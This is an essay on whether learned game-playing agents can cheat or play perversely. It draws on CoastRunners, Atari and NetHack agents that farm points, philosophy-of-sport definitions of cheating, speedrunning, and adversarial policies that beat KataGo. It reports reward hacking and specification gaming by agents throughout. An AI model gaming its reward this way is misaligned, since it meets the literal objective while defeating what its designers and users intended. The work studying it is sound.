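# Whether learned game-playing systems can be said to cheat or to play perversely

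## How a game-playing system learns, and what it is never told

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make higher scores more likely. Games suit this method because most already have a score. Programs trained this way have beaten experts at Go and at many video games. Some have also scored many points in ways that a spectator would hardly call playing the game, and people describe those strategies as perverse, as exploits or as cheating. Nobody told the programs what the games were for, so it is debatable whether these words can apply to them.

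The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a browser game about a motorboat race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play it (an agent is a system that observes a game, chooses actions and is trained on the results). The agent steered into an isolated lagoon instead of following the course, and turned there in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

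CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route, but none directly for progress around the course. The researchers wanted a racing game for an internal benchmark, and they trained on the score because they assumed it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. That is a fair assumption for people, but it depends on the player wanting to race. Someone who is racing anyway passes the targets on the way, so covering more of the course earns more points.

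According to OpenAI, the points for targets were the game's ordinary score, which human players earn too. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) instead describes them as a "shaping reward", meaning an extra reward that steers a learner towards the real goal. By the game's ordinary score, the agent did very well, so anyone who says it cheated has to appeal to something other than the score.

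### From screen to button press

At each step of a game, the agent receives an observation, which may be the picture on the screen or a list of facts such as positions and speeds. It picks an action from a fixed set. The game then moves on, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that is often the change in score since the last step. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over a whole game.

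Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this could work from raw video. They trained a neural network (a mathematical function with a great many adjustable parameters) on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular around 1980. The input was the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, with the last four frames stacked together so that movement would show. The output was one number for each available action, between 4 and 18 of them depending on the game. Each number was an estimate of the rewards to come if the agent took that action. The sum in question is

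R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Write Q(s, a) for the highest such sum that the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. Then

Q(s, a) = the average of [ r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the situation that follows and a′ ranges over the actions available there. A move is worth what it pays at once plus the discounted worth of the best continuation. Training nudges the network's estimates towards agreement with this equation, using steps of play that the system has stored.

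The estimates are meaningless at first, so Mnih and colleagues had the agent begin by acting entirely at random, then lowered the share of random actions to one in ten over the first million frames. They trained it for ten million frames in total. The finished system beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

A boat trained this way could easily end up in a lagoon. Steering at random, it knocks over a target now and then. The estimate for that action in that situation rises, and the equation then raises the estimates for the moves that led up to it. Where targets keep coming back, the best continuation always includes another target, so the estimates climb further. The finish line gains value only if the boat reaches it during training and is rewarded there. Clark and Amodei do not name their algorithm, so this is a sketch of the family of algorithms,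 not a reconstruction of their run. But OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), which announced the software platform they were using, describes a similar standard procedure, in which agents start from scratch and "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials", repeating whatever happened to bring reward.

### What reaches the learner

A from-scratch learner is an agent that begins with random parameters and no human examples, text or instructions. It receives only pixels or some other description of the state, a set of actions, a numerical reward, and a signal that the game is over.

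The system does not get the game's title or manual. It does not know what a race is or what other players expect of someone who enters one. The word FINISH may appear on the screen, but to an untrained network it is just a patch of bright pixels, and the network learns to respond to it only if it helps predict reward. For browser games, OpenAI's platform automatically clicked through any menus needed to start the game, so a page of instructions among them would have gone by before the agent's first move. A separate program read the score off the screen and sent it to the agent as the reward.

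Mnih and colleagues wrote that their network learned from nothing but the video, the reward, the end-of-game signal and the possible actions, "just as a human player would". A person does receive roughly the same information during play, but the comparison leaves out what the person already knows. Someone playing Space Invaders for the first time knows what an invader is and that being shot is bad, and has probably played another game before. Experiments have since shown that human players rely heavily on such prior knowledge. The network starts with no equivalent and does not build one up from game to game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that in the Atari work a network trained on one game could not play another well.

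Each of the remedies Clark and Amodei suggested would supply something that human players already have and the agent lacked. The agent could imitate human players, the vast majority of whom would try to complete the course. People could also rate the agent's games, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. Finally, a system could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for a new one from the fact that races usually have a finish. They were cautious about this last suggestion because a system might carry over the wrong lesson, for example that driving off the road is never a big deal.

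The boat was not an isolated case. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018), which released a later platform with over a thousand games, reports "numerous examples" of agents that farmed points and ignored what the developers called the game's "implicit mission". In two of the games, Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, the character got stuck in an endless loop because points came quickly there. Because the mission was only implicit, the learner had no way to receive it.

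*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such anecdotes, describes a case from NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the depths and carry it back to the surface. Success is so rare that a learner rewarded only for succeeding would almost never receive a reward to learn from, so researchers commonly train on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there repeatedly. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". They also observe that a human playing the boat game can keep a hierarchy of goals in mind, with the race above the points, while the algorithm only has the score to maximise.

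### An invented race

The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from CoastRunners. Suppose a game lasts at most 200 steps and a boat must choose one of two routes at the start, with no switching later.

- The course takes 100 steps. It pays 10 points every 10 steps and a bonus of 50 at the finish line, and then the game ends. The total is 100 + 50 = 150 points.
- The loop pays 30 points every 15 steps for as long as the game lasts. In 200 steps there is time for 13 payments, so the total is 390 points.

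A procedure that increases the sum of rewards will settle on the loop if it tries both routes often enough to compare them. Finishing yields less partly because it ends the game with 100 steps left in which the boat could have scored. Even if a second race began at once, the two races would yield only 300 in total. With rewards discounted by a factor γ of 0.99 per step, the loop is still worth about twice as much as finishing, measured from the start.

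If the bonus is B, finishing yields 100 + B and the loop yields 390, so finishing is the better policy only if B is greater than 290. Raising the bonus from 289 to 291 therefore switches the ideal learner from circling to racing. Nothing else about the game changes, and a human player would see the same race at both settings. The learner doesn't understand anything at 291 that it missed at 289. The bonus is one of the numbers in the sum, and nothing in the calculation marks it as the purpose of the game.

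This applies as much to the agent that behaves as intended as to the odd one. A boat that finishes the race because the bonus is 300 is following the larger sum, just as the circling boat did, but in its case the larger sum happens to come from doing what the designer wanted. It has not grasped the point of racing.

A routine engineering choice can make the problem worse. Scores differ widely between Atari games, so Mnih and colleagues counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1 during training. They warned that this could affect performance because the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. Under that rule, the course in the invented race yields at most 11 (ten payments and the bonus), while the loop yields 13. However large the designer made the bonus to stress that finishing was the aim, the learner would still receive it as 1, and the loop would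 still earn more.

### The words in dispute

Clark and Amodei did not call the boat a cheat, and their title places the fault in the reward function. But they also wrote that a badly specified reward leads an agent to "subvert its environment", which sounds much more like an accusation against the agent. The whole vocabulary for this behavior is similarly inconsistent about whether the fault lies with the reward function or the agent.

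"Perverse" comes from the Latin for "turned the wrong way". A perverse strategy scores well while defeating the evident point of the game. The word's use in writing about AI owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he used "perverse instantiation" to describe a very capable system satisfying the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who set it. In his example, a system asked to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a permanent grin. Bostrom allowed that such a system might understand that its programmers meant something else, but have no goal of doing what they meant. The boat differs because it had no access to what anybody meant.

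To cheat is, roughly, to break the rules of a game for advantage while appearing to follow them, and the word has always implied blame. The verb is shortened from "escheat", the reversion of land to the Crown or a lord when its holder died without heirs. It took on its bad sense because the officials who collected such land were known for taking more than they were owed.

An exploit is a strategy that benefits from using a feature of a game or its software in a way the designer did not intend. The noun once meant a feat, but its present sense comes mostly from computer security, where it means a technique for taking advantage of a flaw in a program. In research on game-playing systems, the word carries no blame. Mnih and colleagues used the verb in 2013 for earlier game-playing networks that benefited from design flaws in several Atari games. Hesse, Schulman and colleagues, in *Retro Contest*,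 use the noun for a policy that slipped through the walls of a level to get further to the right, where the points were.

"Specification gaming" is the youngest of these terms and comes from AI research. Krakovna and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and by 2020 they had collected around 60 examples. One of their illustrations is a student who copies another's homework, which most teachers would call cheating. Many researchers call the same thing "reward hacking", a phrase that Amodei and others popularised in a 2016 paper on safety problems. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* later gave it a formal definition.

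There are three main views on whether any of this language fits a system like the boat. The first is that a system without understanding cannot cheat, because cheating requires some understanding of the rule or purpose being violated. The second is that the words describe a mismatch between what the system did and what its designer intended, so they apply regardless of what the system knew. The third is that whether a system cheats depends on whether it represents the rule it is breaking. By that standard, the boat probably did not cheat, but an agent built on a language model might, because its training text is full of games, rules and cheats.

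## What makes a human player a cheat

"Cheat" is a word for people, so it helps to know what a person has to do to deserve it. Philosophers of sport have argued about this for decades, usually in reply to *The Grasshopper* (1978), in which Bernard Suits set out to define what it is to play a game. His short answer was that playing is a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The full definition, which Reiland, in *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, spells out step by step, has four ingredients. In golf they look like this:

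- The prelusory goal is the result the player is trying to bring about, described without mentioning the game. In golf it is a ball in a hole. ("Lusory" comes from the Latin for play, so "prelusory" means roughly "before play".)
- The permitted means are the ways of getting there that the rules allow. A golfer hits the ball with a club.
- The constitutive rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. It would be quicker to walk to the green and drop the ball in by hand, but golf forbids it.
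- The lusory attitude is the player's reason for putting up with this. Golfers accept the rules because without them there would be no golf.

The player's attitude matters as much as the rest. Someone who pushes a ball along a filthy ditch with a stick is also using an inefficient method, but only because they don't want to reach in, and they would gladly use a hand if the ditch were clean. In *Philosophy of Games*, Nguyen (2017) points out that if getting a basketball through the hoop were valuable in itself, one could turn up at an empty court with a stepladder.

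Suits also described three people who might sit at a chessboard without properly playing. The trifler makes only legal moves but isn't trying to achieve checkmate, and might instead want to arrange the pawns in a pretty pattern. The cheat wants checkmate and moves a knight to a better square while the opponent is looking away. The spoilsport cares about neither the rules nor the goal and tips the board over.

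A person who drove the CoastRunners boat in circles for points would be hard to place in this scheme, because they are a trifler if the goal is to finish the race but are playing well if the goal is a high score. Either way, they aren't a cheat unless some rule forbids circling, and it isn't obvious where to find such a rule.

### Can a cheat be playing the game?

Under Suits's definition, playing a game requires using only the permitted means, so someone who uses a forbidden one isn't playing and therefore can't win. Philosophers call this the logical incompatibility thesis. Craig Lehman objected to it in 1981 with the case of Gaylord Perry, a baseball pitcher who, many fans believed, threw an illegal pitch called the spitball. Even if the fans were right, it would be absurd to conclude that nobody played baseball on the days when Perry pitched.

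Wolf-Root (2018), in *Pre-Game Cheating and Playing the Game*, defends Suits by narrowing the thesis. Suits defined playing a game, which is different from defining a game. His definition implies that a person isn't playing while breaking a rule, but not that there was no game or that the cheat never took part in it.

Even the narrower claim leads to a puzzle, which the philosopher Michael Ridge set out in 2015 as four premises:

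1. Anyone who plays a game at a given time follows its rules at that time.
2. Anyone who cheats at a game at a given time violates its rules at that time.
3. Anyone who cheats at a game at a given time is playing it at that time.
4. Cheating is possible.

These premises can't all be true, because a cheat would have to follow and violate the same rules at once. Wolf-Root gives up premise 3. Premise 1 comes from Suits, premise 2 is close to true by definition, and nobody seriously doubts premise 4. Wolf-Root's example is a golfer who nudges her ball a millimetre towards the hole with her foot. She may be playing golf just before and just after, but the nudge itself isn't golf. Wolf-Root admits that this is hard to argue for except by appeal to intuition.

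Ridge thinks the position breaks down for someone who cheats from start to finish, since it implies that person never played at all. Under the tournament chess rules he cites, a player who makes two illegal moves loses the game, and a loss lowers the player's rating, whereas a default doesn't change it. So someone whose first two moves are illegal has lost the game, which seems odd if they never played it.

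Wolf-Root replies that a rating system has to record something, and may record a loss where there was no game. A sprinter who misses a semi-final also "loses" for the purposes of qualifying, though he didn't run. This deals with the chess case well enough, but Wolf-Root concedes that the constant cheat isn't failing to play in the same way as someone who stays at home. A sprinter who has taken a banned drug breaks a rule at every stride, but he still waits for the gun and stays in his lane. If he isn't playing, something else must connect him to the game he is cheating at. Wolf-Root looks for the connection in nested games, which are smaller contests inside larger ones, but it might simply be that he entered the race.

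### Breaking a rule without leaving the game

Wolf-Root also replies to the chess case by distinguishing constitutive rules from regulative ones. Constitutive rules fix what counts as a move. A bishop moves diagonally, so someone who slides it diagonally and then one square up hasn't made a chess move at all. A player who breaks a regulative rule is still playing but incurs a penalty. A footballer who passes to a teammate in an offside position is still playing football, though the other side gets the ball. Perhaps the ban on two illegal moves in a row is also regulative, in which case Ridge's player did play the game, and lost.

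The distinction is easier to state than to apply. Hemmingsen (2020), in *Cheaters Never Prosper?*, points out that one can't identify a constitutive rule by asking whether the game stops when somebody breaks it, because that is what the distinction is meant to explain.

MacRae (2023), in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, argues that the logical incompatibility thesis holds for chess but fails for team sports. The rules of chess specify every permissible move precisely, so a forbidden move is invalid, as a will can be, and doesn't count. Ice hockey gives its players far more freedom. A slow defender who grabs a faster opponent commits a foul, but the foul is still part of hockey, partly because it reveals the difference in speed that the sport is meant to test. A cheat can therefore win in a team sport, depending largely on whether the officials notice.

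### What binds a player

All this assumes that people know what the rules are, and philosophers disagree about that too. Formalists look only to the official rules. Nguyen similarly argues in *The right way to play a game* that rules specify what the game is, rather than how to interpret it. The standard objection is the deliberate foul, as when a soccer defender brings down an attacker who has a clear shot, because conceding a free kick is better than conceding an almost certain goal. Spectators may dislike this, but nobody thinks the match has ended. Fred D'Agostino added in 1981 that if playing means following the rules, cheats aren't players, so it makes little sense to penalise them.

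D'Agostino proposed that every game has an ethos, a set of "unofficial, implicit conventions" about how to apply the rules in practice. What counts as a foul may differ between a casual game of soccer and a professional match. An act can therefore break the written rules and still be acceptable within the game. Hemmingsen mentions referees in ice hockey and American football who ignore minor infractions to keep play moving, and seem to do so more in the playoffs, when more people are watching.

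This fits how people behave, but as the philosopher Nicholas Dixon noted, someone who takes convention as the standard can't criticise a practice once everyone accepts it. The ethos can also be compatible with Suits's definition. *Formalism Conventionalized* defends that definition by adding David Lewis's theory of conventions, on which people coordinate by doing what they expect others to do. Conventions then determine which rules are the rules of the game.

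Interpretivists read a game's rules in light of its purpose. J. S. Russell holds that sports are tests of athletic excellence, and that officials should apply the rules in ways that protect that excellence. An interpretivist can say that an accepted practice is bad for the game, which is an advantage over D'Agostino's view. But the method depends on knowing the game's purpose. Hemmingsen applies it to a gambler who plays roulette only to win the prize. Roulette has no skill to protect, so winning the prize is the only purpose left. Hemmingsen concludes that a gambler who uses magnets and deceives the croupier into paying out has broken the rules but is still playing the game, a conclusion that might count against the method.

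### Pretence and unearned victory

The dispute over which rules bind a player doesn't explain why a cheat is usually also a liar. The historian Johan Huizinga described play as taking place inside a "magic circle", a temporary world with its own roles and rules. He wrote that the cheat "pretends to be playing the game" and outwardly still acknowledges the circle. A spoilsport who tips over the board isn't pretending. Parker (2006), in *Cheating by Video Game Participants*, considers Huizinga's definition the best available and concludes that fraud is central to cheating. The cheat usually breaks a rule that defines the game and hides the breach.

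Warren Fraleigh, another philosopher of sport, gave a fuller definition in 2003. He defined a cheat as someone who intentionally violates a shared, appropriate interpretation of the rules to gain an advantage, and who tries to avoid detection to escape the penalty. This excludes the soccer defender, who fouls openly and expects to be penalized.

MacRae (2023), in *A functional analysis of cheating and corruption in sports*, starts from the purpose of competition, which is to get people to train hard and display skill by trying to beat one another. In the central cases of cheating, a competitor breaks the norms of the sport to get a victory they haven't earned. This defeats the purpose of the contest and is also morally wrong. A careless foul is a mistake but not a moral wrong, like an incorrect answer on a logic test.

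MacRae's example is Rosie Ruiz, who joined the 1980 Boston Marathon less than a mile from the end, crossed the line ahead of the women who had run the whole way, and kept the title for about a week. She gained an unfair advantage, but MacRae doesn't think cheating always requires one. Suppose two teams each deliberately injure the other's best player. Neither gains an advantage, but both have cheated, because the match no longer tests what it was meant to test.

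Russell doubts that any definition will work. People apply "cheating" to so many different wrongs that he thinks the word doesn't name a distinctive kind of wrong. MacRae answers that a theory should explain the central cases and needn't fit every loose use. That is a fair reply, but it limits what the theory can settle, because MacRae is writing about team sports with physical opposition, and a solitary video game is very different.

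### Is the code the rulebook?

People who play a board game have to learn and apply its rules, and they can agree to change them. Duarte and Holanda (2022) observe in *Rules agency* that in a digital game the device applies and enforces the rules, and the players just learn to play. Scully-Blaker, in *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, calls the code a game's explicit rules, as distinct from the implicit rules that players assume, for example that nobody can walk through a wall.

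If the code is the rulebook, a player cannot break a rule from inside the game. A wall that lets a character through at one corner is, as coded, a wall with a gap. This position resembles an extreme version of MacRae's account of chess, since a forbidden move never appears on the board. On this view, no in-game exploit could be cheating, however bizarre it looked, and a player could cheat only by tampering with the program or the machine.

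Ricksand, in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, objects that treating a game's code as its rules permits too much. Programmers write cheat codes, secret inputs that make a character invincible or skip whole levels. These are part of the code, so anyone who holds this view has to allow them. People who race through games competitively almost always reject them.

Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, makes the better suggestion that we think of the code as the game's physics. When Dick Fosbury began going over the high-jump bar backwards, he used the laws of nature in a way that other jumpers hadn't thought of. Those laws determine what is possible, but not what is allowed. A high jumper who used a ladder would also be acting within the laws of physics, but would break a rule that people made. Likewise, code that makes it possible for a character to pass through a wall doesn't determine whether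 a player is allowed to do it.

Hemmingsen doesn't think the designer's wishes determine whether a player has cheated. An author intends people to read the chapters of a book in order, but a reader who jumps around has broken no rule. Ricksand gives more weight to intentions, and thinks a player can often tell from the game itself how it is meant to be played. But recognizing that intention doesn't mean the player has agreed to follow it as a rule.

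*Solving the Puzzle of Cheating in Video Games* (2025) notes that some philosophers define cheating as breaking the rules of the game, and others as breaking the rules between players. Someone playing alone has made no agreement with anybody, so there may be no rules between players to break. In the 1987 game The Legend of Zelda, a player who enters the name ZELDA goes straight to the Second Quest without finishing the first. Parker, who uses cheat codes to get past one unwinnable race in a Simpsons driving game, compares such shortcuts to cheating at solitaire and doesn't think it matters whether we call them cheating.

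### One trick, two categories

Speedrunners compete to finish a video game as fast as possible and post their times on online leaderboards. They have had to make their own rules for what the code doesn't settle. Most games have several categories of run, such as "Any%", in which the runner only has to reach the ending, and "100%", in which the runner usually has to collect everything on the way. Communities also rank runs with glitches separately from runs without them. Some runners use "glitch" for a faulty feature and "exploit" for a working feature that produces a result nobody intended, but "exploit" in its broader sense covers both.

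Speedrunners of The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time use a glitch called the "wrong warp". According to MediaCommons' *The Life and Death of Ocarina of Time Speedrunning*, players found that using a bottle in an unexpected way let them alter values in the game's memory and teleport from a portal near the beginning to one at the end. Hemmingsen reports that the Any% record fell from 46 minutes to 21. A similar trick in Grand Theft Auto: Vice City cut the record from around 53 minutes to 12. Runners kept both tricks in the open category and created new categories that exclude them.

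The same button presses can set a record on one leaderboard and disqualify a run on another. The code and the runner's skill and knowledge are the same in both cases, and only the category differs. This is strong evidence against treating the code as the rulebook, at least for speedrunning, and it supports D'Agostino's idea that shared practice is what binds a player. It is also consistent with Suits's definition. Hemmingsen describes speedrunning as a "metagame", a new game that players build on top of an existing one. Loading the ending directly would be the most efficient way to reach it, but runners accept a harder way because otherwise there would be no contest.

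Hemmingsen lists four things runners may not do even in the glitched categories: modify the hardware, alter the code, pass off pieces of several runs as one, or use cheat codes. The ban on cheat codes is the hardest to explain. In Grand Theft Auto IV, a player can restore health and ammunition by entering secret numbers on the character's phone, and every category forbids it. Yet runners of Ocarina of Time freely use a glitch that makes the character practically invincible.

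Ricksand suggests an interpretivist reason for banning cheat codes, namely that they remove the challenge the game is supposed to pose. But some permitted glitches remove just as much of it. Hemmingsen's explanation is that speedrunners value subverting the designers' intentions, and a player who types in a code the designers provided isn't subverting them. This seems right, but nobody could have worked it out from the purpose of the original game without looking at what speedrunners do.

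Ricksand dislikes how arbitrary this makes the rules. The Ocarina of Time community settles what counts as a glitch by voting, so a run could be a record one year and invalid the next. He proposes that a glitchless run should allow any technique that doesn't contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. A character could use a bomb blast to jump further, because bombs in that world push people, but couldn't walk through solid walls. Ricksand accepts that this would disqualify most runs now on the lists. His rule may well be better, but a runner who ignores it today isn't cheating, because nobody has adopted it.

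He also argues that glitches count as cheating under Fraleigh's definition, because the game checks where the character is and the runner evades that check. This stretches the idea of detection too far. Fraleigh's cheat hides from someone who would impose a penalty, but a runner in a glitched category has nothing to hide from the judges. A runner who submits several spliced recordings as one is a much better example of Fraleigh's cheat.

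### Five conditions

These accounts suggest five conditions a person might have to meet to count as a cheat. Fraleigh's definition comes closest to requiring all five.

1. A rule or norm is in force. Every account requires this. Formalists look for it in the official rules, D'Agostino in shared practice, and interpretivists in the purpose of the game. MacRae looks to the norms that make a contest reveal who is better. If the code is the only rulebook, no move inside a video game can meet this condition.

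2. The player is bound by it. For Suits, players take on the rules by accepting them for the sake of the game. Fraleigh requires that the participants share the rules, and D'Agostino's conventions are shared by their nature. MacRae holds that competitors agree to follow the rules as a condition of playing, and that a crooked referee is corrupt but can't be a cheat.

3. The player knows of it. Fraleigh requires an intentional violation, and nobody can intend to violate a rule they have never heard of. Huizinga's pretence requires knowledge as well, and so, less directly, does the moral fault in MacRae's account. Ridge's premises mention only the violation. Wolf-Root treats violation as necessary for cheating and leaves the complete definition open, so formalism alone doesn't settle whether a beginner who innocently moves a bishop the wrong way has cheated. Most people would say not.

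4. The breach is for advantage. Suits's cheat breaks the rules in pursuit of the goal, and Fraleigh's wants an advantage for himself or his team. MacRae requires that the cheat be after an unearned victory, even if nobody ends up with an unfair edge. Parker is looser and allows any aim the player happens to have, including spoiling the game for others.

5. The player conceals the breach. Huizinga and Parker build this into the idea of cheating, and Fraleigh requires at least an attempt. MacRae goes further and holds that a player whom the officials catch in the act only intended to cheat. Concealment has no place in Suits's definition or in Ridge's premises. On their terms, the golfer who nudges her ball in front of a crowd has stopped playing golf just as surely as one who waits until nobody is looking.

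## The view that a system without understanding cannot cheat

A from-scratch learner knows even less about its game than the beginner who innocently moves a bishop the wrong way, so on the first view it can't cheat either, however strange its play looks. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) ask "Is the AI Agent Cheating?" in an appendix heading, and they answer after examining how trained networks played two Atari games. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.)

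### What the networks responded to

An Atari network turns the pixels on the screen into an estimate of future reward for each action, using several layers of simple units. Lapuschkin and colleagues wanted to know which pixels the chosen action depended on. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the estimate for that action and shares it out backwards through the layers. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

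relevance of unit i = the sum, over every unit j that i feeds, of (i's contribution to j ÷ all contributions to j) × relevance of j

If a unit has a relevance of 6, and the two units below it contributed 2 and 1 to its activity, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the original estimate. The researchers then drew these scores over the screen as a heatmap.

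They also tried the method on a program that sorted photographs and found, as nobody had noticed before, that it recognised many horses by a source tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this tag. When the researchers pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the program's answer changed from car to horse. They describe this reliance on the tag as what humans would call "cheating", though the program does not seem to have any rule in mind that it could break.

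In Video Pinball, a player normally uses the flippers to keep the ball from falling out at the bottom. The player can also nudge the table, but too much nudging brings a penalty called a tilt. The trained agent only nudged, and the flippers never influenced its choices. It first steered the ball through a pipe at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. The heatmaps showed that its choices depended on the icons at the bottom of the screen that count these passes. After the fourth pass, the relevance moved to a pipe at the top left, and the agent bounced the ball through that pipe indefinitely, scoring each time. It never tilted the table, though a real table would probably have tilted after a few strong shoves.

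In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent dug a tunnel up one side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around above it and break bricks without the paddle. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks for 200 rounds each and measured how relevant different objects were to the networks' decisions. The ball became relevant first, the paddle a little later, and the tunnel after roughly 40 rounds. Human players dig tunnels too, so the strategy is not perverse, and the researchers call it "very efficient".

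But the same agent sometimes failed to launch a new ball after losing one. In one run, the paddle had moved right, missed the ball, and stopped half hidden at the edge of the screen. The network output "right" again, but the paddle couldn't go any further, so the picture didn't change and the network repeated the same action forever. In normal use, one action in ten was random, so a random action would eventually launch the ball. The network had learned to press the launch button early in training, but it rarely met this situation once the wall was nearly clear, and the response faded.

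This is the paper's best evidence for the first view, because a person who had dug a tunnel to score would press the button. The pinball heatmaps are weaker evidence, since a person who had mastered nudging might also ignore the flippers.

Lapuschkin and colleagues say that nudging and tunnelling may look like cheating to us, but "from the agent's point of view" they are clever ways to maximise reward. They argue first that the agent is doing what its training equation specifies, and second that human fair play depends on unwritten agreements that people enforce, for example by shunning those who break them, whereas the agent faces no such consequences. The second reason is weak, since a person who is sure of getting away with it can still cheat. Their answer is also hard to reconcile with their remark that the agent "purposely wants to build a tunnel", because something with purposes and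 a point of view would be a fairly good candidate for a cheat. The first view is stronger if it doesn't attribute a point of view to the agent and says only that a rule can affect a from-scratch learner only by changing its observations or its reward.

### Who knew what in NetHack

Dharna and colleagues state the same idea plainly when they remark that the NetHack agents "did not know" they shouldn't stay on the early levels for points. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' own account, complicates the case because humans had much of the knowledge.

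The organisers ranked entries by the number of games won and broke ties by median score. No entry came close to winning a game, so median score decided the ranking. The three best entries overall were hand-written programs, not learned systems. Even the best entry in the neural track used hand-written rules for exploration, with a trained network for fighting.

Hambro and colleagues describe some entries as intentionally keeping the character on the top levels, where weak characters were safer. They list the winning neural entry among those that appear to have stayed on the first level. Its exploration rules were hand-written, so its developers probably chose to keep it there. Many characters starved as a result, because a character that doesn't explore runs out of food. Some programs also ended a game once they had enough points, to save time. Hambro and colleagues write that "many teams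 indulged in strategies" that raised the score at the expense of progress, which puts the responsibility on the teams.

So at least some of the programmers knew better, even though their programs didn't. The programmers weren't cheating either, since they were competing under a published ranking. The case still matters for the first view because it shows how easily "the agent stayed upstairs for points" can describe a decision that people made.

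### A very large blackjack card

Frank Lantz, a game designer, goes further and argues that systems like AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, don't play games at all. He says that Bowser, the villain of Super Mario Bros., is a set of rules inside the game, and that asking whether Bowser is playing it is like asking whether Hamlet is acting. He extends the argument to the computer opponent in a strategy game such as StarCraft 2, which seems more like a player. If the same code controlled both that opponent and an enemy commander in the game's story, he argues, it would be odd to say that the code was playing in one mode and not in the other.

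Lantz's main example is a card printed with the best way to play blackjack. A person who follows the card is playing blackjack, but the card itself is not, because it is a strategy that a player uses. The card arguably distinguishes a dealer's 6 from a dealer's 7, since it gives different instructions for each, but it can't distinguish blackjack from gin rummy, so it can't identify the game as something to enter or leave. Lantz thinks AlphaGo is like the card, only much more complex.

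Lantz does count the casino as a player, because it chooses to offer the game, notices how it is doing, changes its strategy and can stop. This is surprising, because a casino does those things only through the people who work there. By the same reasoning, a NetHack team together with its program was a player, and so is KataGo, a leading Go program, together with its developers. Lantz more or less accepts this. He describes the KataGo team noticing that the program is losing and deciding to do something about it, and says, "This is what playing a game looks like!"

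If he is right, calling the boat in CoastRunners a cheat is a category mistake, like calling the card a cheat. But his argument needs evidence that a skilful program really is stuck inside its game, and for this he cites an attack on KataGo.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes other networks trained to beat it.

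Each attacking network began with random parameters and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but didn't use its internal parameters. They trained the attacker first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

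The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass. It held one corner and left scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer Go rules KataGo had trained on, KataGo could not count the territory around the scattered stones. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

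This patch did not stop a second attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until just before the capture. The attacker was not good at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine free stones. Other people have since repeated the trick against several programs. Lantz, who calls himself a mediocre amateur, writes that he could do it too.

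KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. That stopped the original attacker, but the attacker became effective again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. The first alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and the second replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. New ring attacks beat the vision transformer as well.

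The table gives results for the other versions. The number of visits is roughly how many future positions KataGo examined before each move. The 2022 and May 2023 figures come from Wang and colleagues, and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no ring training | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
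| 2022, no ring training | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, ring training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, ring training | Retrained ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, more ring training | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, more ring training | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, still more ring training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
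| After nine rounds of defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
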